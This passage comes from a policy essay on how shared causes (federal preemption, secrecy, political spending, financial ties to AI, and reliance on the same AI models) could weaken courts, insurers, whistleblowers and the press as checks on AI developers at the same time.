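| Add another way to discover the danger, with a probability of 0.2 | 45.5% |
| Double the chance of disclosure to 0.8 | 70% |

An insider's silence limits every check that depends on disclosure, just as a common cause limits a set of parallel checks. Doubling the chance that the insider discloses would double the overall chance that a check works, while adding a fourth actor would raise it by only 2.5 percentage points.

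These probabilities are invented, and real checks don't always need an insider. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and the British sub-postmasters saw the false shortfalls on their own screens. With these numbers, though, even a weak second source of information, such as an outside tester with a 20% chance of finding the danger, adds about four times as much as a fourth actor.

Five causes could weaken several checks at once, whether or not the checks form a chain. In the table, direct effects remove some of a check's own power, money or information, while indirect effects reach the check through another institution.

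| Cause | Courts | Insurers | Insiders | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state law | Direct: blocks state claims | Indirect: leaves less liability to insure | Direct: can remove state whistleblower protection | Indirect: fewer sources and court records |
| Secrecy | Direct: later victims cannot use sealed evidence | Direct: hides incidents and the cost of claims | Direct: contracts discourage disclosure | Direct: keeps documents from reporters |
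| Political spending | Indirect: legislators can limit lawsuits | Indirect: legislators decide whether cover is compulsory | Indirect: legislators decide who gets protection | None: the Constitution prevents most laws against publishing |
| Financial dependence on AI | Indirect: pension funds that could sue also own AI shares | Direct: investments may fall when claims arrive | Direct: employees own shares in their company | Direct: owners earn money from developers |
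| Use of the same AI models | Direct: judges' staff and lawyers may repeat the same errors | Direct: underwriters may misjudge the same risks | None: employees see the evidence at work | Direct: reporters may overlook the same facts |

### A federal law that overrides state law

A federal law that overrides state laws can affect both customers and employees, as it did in the airline industry. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state laws relating to their prices, routes and services. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the ban blocked passengers' claims under a state consumer protection law. In 2002 a federal appeals court decided that the ban also stopped a flight attendant from using Minnesota's whistleblower law. She had lost her job after refusing a flight she believed would break safety rules. The appeals court did not overrule that decision until 2017.

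If a similar law for AI halved both the chance of disclosure and the chance that a court acts, the chance of any action in the chain above would fall from 35% to about 16%. Nearly all of the drop would come from the lost disclosures, because halving the court's chance alone would leave the total at 32.5%. But the calculation counts a newspaper article and a court judgment equally, although only the court can make a company pay.

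Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies the main attempts to override them over the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The proposed statement treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

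Federal pressure on states has had mixed results. Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, more of them were doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But in May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once.

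A federal law could also let the federal government control state enforcement without abolishing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft would have let state attorneys general sue developers that broke the new audit rules. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, states could not have started new cases over them, and their existing cases would have paused. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could have filed a weak suit and let it drag on. States could still have sued under their general laws, as California has.

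Overriding state AI laws does less harm if Congress replaces the checks those laws provided. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's separate draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

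The most direct remedy is what Representative Lori Trahan calls "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. To protect both courts and insiders, the federal law would have to explicitly preserve negligence claims and state whistleblower laws. Developers would still face several sets of rules, however, and judges might spend years deciding which state laws count as more protective.

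Reporting channels outside the federal executive branch would also help. The June draft would have required private verifiers to alert participating state attorneys general within seven days if a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could give employees a clear right to do the same. Each state office would then need secure storage and people who understand the reports. Every extra recipient also makes a leak of dangerous information more likely.

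### Secrecy

Secrecy is the only cause in the table that directly affects all four checks. Employment contracts can silence insiders. Protective orders, which seal the evidence in a lawsuit, and confidential settlements can force the next victim, insurers and reporters to investigate from scratch.

Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of defective-product cases in federal courts over 20 years. No comparable count exists for AI lawsuits, most of which are too recent.

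New laws can add to the secrecy. The June draft would have given verifiers access to developers' staff and unredacted records, so the verifiers' reports might have become the best outside evidence on frontier safety. But it would have exempted those reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. State attorneys general could have asked for the reports, while reporters and insurers would have had no right to see them. Developers would have had to keep unredacted copies for at least five years, so a victim might have obtained them through discovery, though only after being harmed.

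CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and thinks it would be the cheapest of its four proposals. The database would follow the model of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. NASA runs that system, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. CSIS wants the database mainly to give insurers the loss figures they lack. If it were public, lawyers could look for earlier incidents like their client's, reporters could spot patterns, and employees could check whether their company had reported what they saw.

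The main drawback of openness is that companies may report less. Pilots report partly because the system gives them some protection from punishment, whereas developers would expect plaintiffs to read every entry. One compromise would be to publish what happened, when and how much damage it did, but keep the developer's own analysis confidential. Even brief entries could reveal a security flaw, so some could be published only after the developer had fixed the flaw.

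NIST is also part of the Commerce Department. If a captured administration cut the database's funding or stopped publishing it, courts, insurers, whistleblowers and the press would all lose the same information at once. Universities or state governments could keep complete copies at little expense, but someone would still have to collect new reports.

### Political spending

Companies that influence legislators can weaken lawsuits, whistleblower protection and insurance requirements at the same time. Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

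Of the two largest political funding networks focused on AI, Leading the Future favours light regulation and one national standard, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The networks' rivalry makes it harder for one company to dominate Congress, but a legislator who relies on either network still depends on a developer's money.

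The spending did little to change who won. Two pro-AI super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either super PAC network also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily, and together the two industries lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Across those 12 races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

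Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Money can influence legislators even when it doesn't change who wins an election. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyalty and makes the groups look powerful. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced this fear.

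Fear could also affect people who write AI laws. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not much of a victory for light regulation. But state legislators considering a safety bill may give more weight to the money spent against Bores than to Lasher's platform.

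The industry can easily afford to try again. The $79 million is less than 0.01% of the $850 billion at which Florida values OpenAI. The new Congress does not meet until January, so nobody knows yet how the money will affect its votes.

These totals also cover only Congress, but many state judges and most attorneys general are elected too. In West Virginia, a coal executive spent $3 million to help elect a judge, who then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the judge should have stepped aside. AI developers may not have tried anything similar, but there is little evidence about their spending on state elections.

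A rule requiring political groups to name their original donors would let voters and reporters see who was paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept investigation that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) adds that a count of direct spending leaves out nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

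Some donors would lose their privacy under disclosure, including people with good reason to fear retaliation from an employer. Companies could still spend as much as they liked, because the Supreme Court has protected their independent political spending since 2010.

### Financial dependence on AI

Investors who want the AI industry to prosper may be less willing to restrain it. By late 2025 the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500, the main American share index, and most of them were investing heavily in AI. An ordinary pension fund therefore has a large stake in the industry even if it never chose to invest in AI. Some funds have also invested directly in developers, as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan did with Anthropic in 2025.

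For an insurer, the greater danger is that it could lose money on its investments just when it has to pay claims. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in assets and expects to pay $8 billion in claims, which leaves a cushion of $2 billion. It has put $1 billion of its assets into the shares and bonds of AI companies. An AI disaster then brings $1 billion in unexpected claims and halves the value of those investments:

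$2 billion − $1 billion − $0.5 billion = $0.5 billion

If the insurer had invested in unrelated companies, it would still have a $1 billion cushion. Insurers hold mostly bonds, which are usually safer than shares, but technology companies now borrow heavily to build data centres. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single sale in October 2025.

There is little direct evidence that such investments have made insurers lenient. Many of these insurers prepared in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, which suggests that their underwriters worry more about claims than about share prices.

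Owning shares can give an investor a reason to sue. Pension funds from New York and Colorado led the lawsuit that produced Boeing's $237.5 million settlement with shareholders. But shareholders sue over their own losses, and they may keep quiet about a danger that has not yet hurt the share price.

Judges are better protected from conflicts of interest, because a federal judge who owns even one share in a company must step aside from its cases. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that 131 federal judges had heard cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. Media owners have no such rule, and many now earn money by licensing articles to AI developers.

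State insurance commissioners could test whether each insurer would survive a fall in the value of its AI investments and a wave of AI claims in the same year. Insurers that failed the test would have to sell some of those investments or hold more capital. Holding more capital is expensive, so premiums would probably rise and some insurers might stop covering AI. Publishers could disclose how much they earn from each developer. This would cost them little, but it might weaken their position when they negotiate the next licence.

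### Relying on the same AI models

Institutions that act as checks on AI developers increasingly use the developers' products. AIG has built underwriting tools with Anthropic's models. Reporters at *The New York Times* have used AI to search hundreds of hours of leaked recordings. In October 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious errors.

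Lawyers in those cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the rulings. It would be harder to notice that two institutions had missed the same evidence. Suppose an insurer and a newspaper give the same 10,000 pages of a developer's records to the same model, and it fails to flag the one email that reveals a danger. Both might conclude that the records contain nothing alarming, and each would be reassured that the other had raised no concern.

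Switching to another company's model would only partly solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More capable models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. The tests used general questions, so they do not show how often models would overlook the same evidence in an investigation.

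Using a developer's model can also give the developer information. If a reporter uploaded a leaked OpenAI document to ChatGPT, a copy would go to OpenAI's servers. A model's assessments of its developer might also be too favorable, although there is little evidence about whether this happens.

Courts, insurers and newsrooms could agree not to use a developer's own model to investigate that developer, and could have people read a random sample of the documents that the software had filtered out. If they checked 500 of 10,000 pages, they would have a 5% chance of finding an important email if there were only one, and about a 40% chance of finding at least one if there were ten. At two minutes a page, the check would take nearly 17 hours. A large insurer could easily spare the time, but a small newsroom might have to give up another story.
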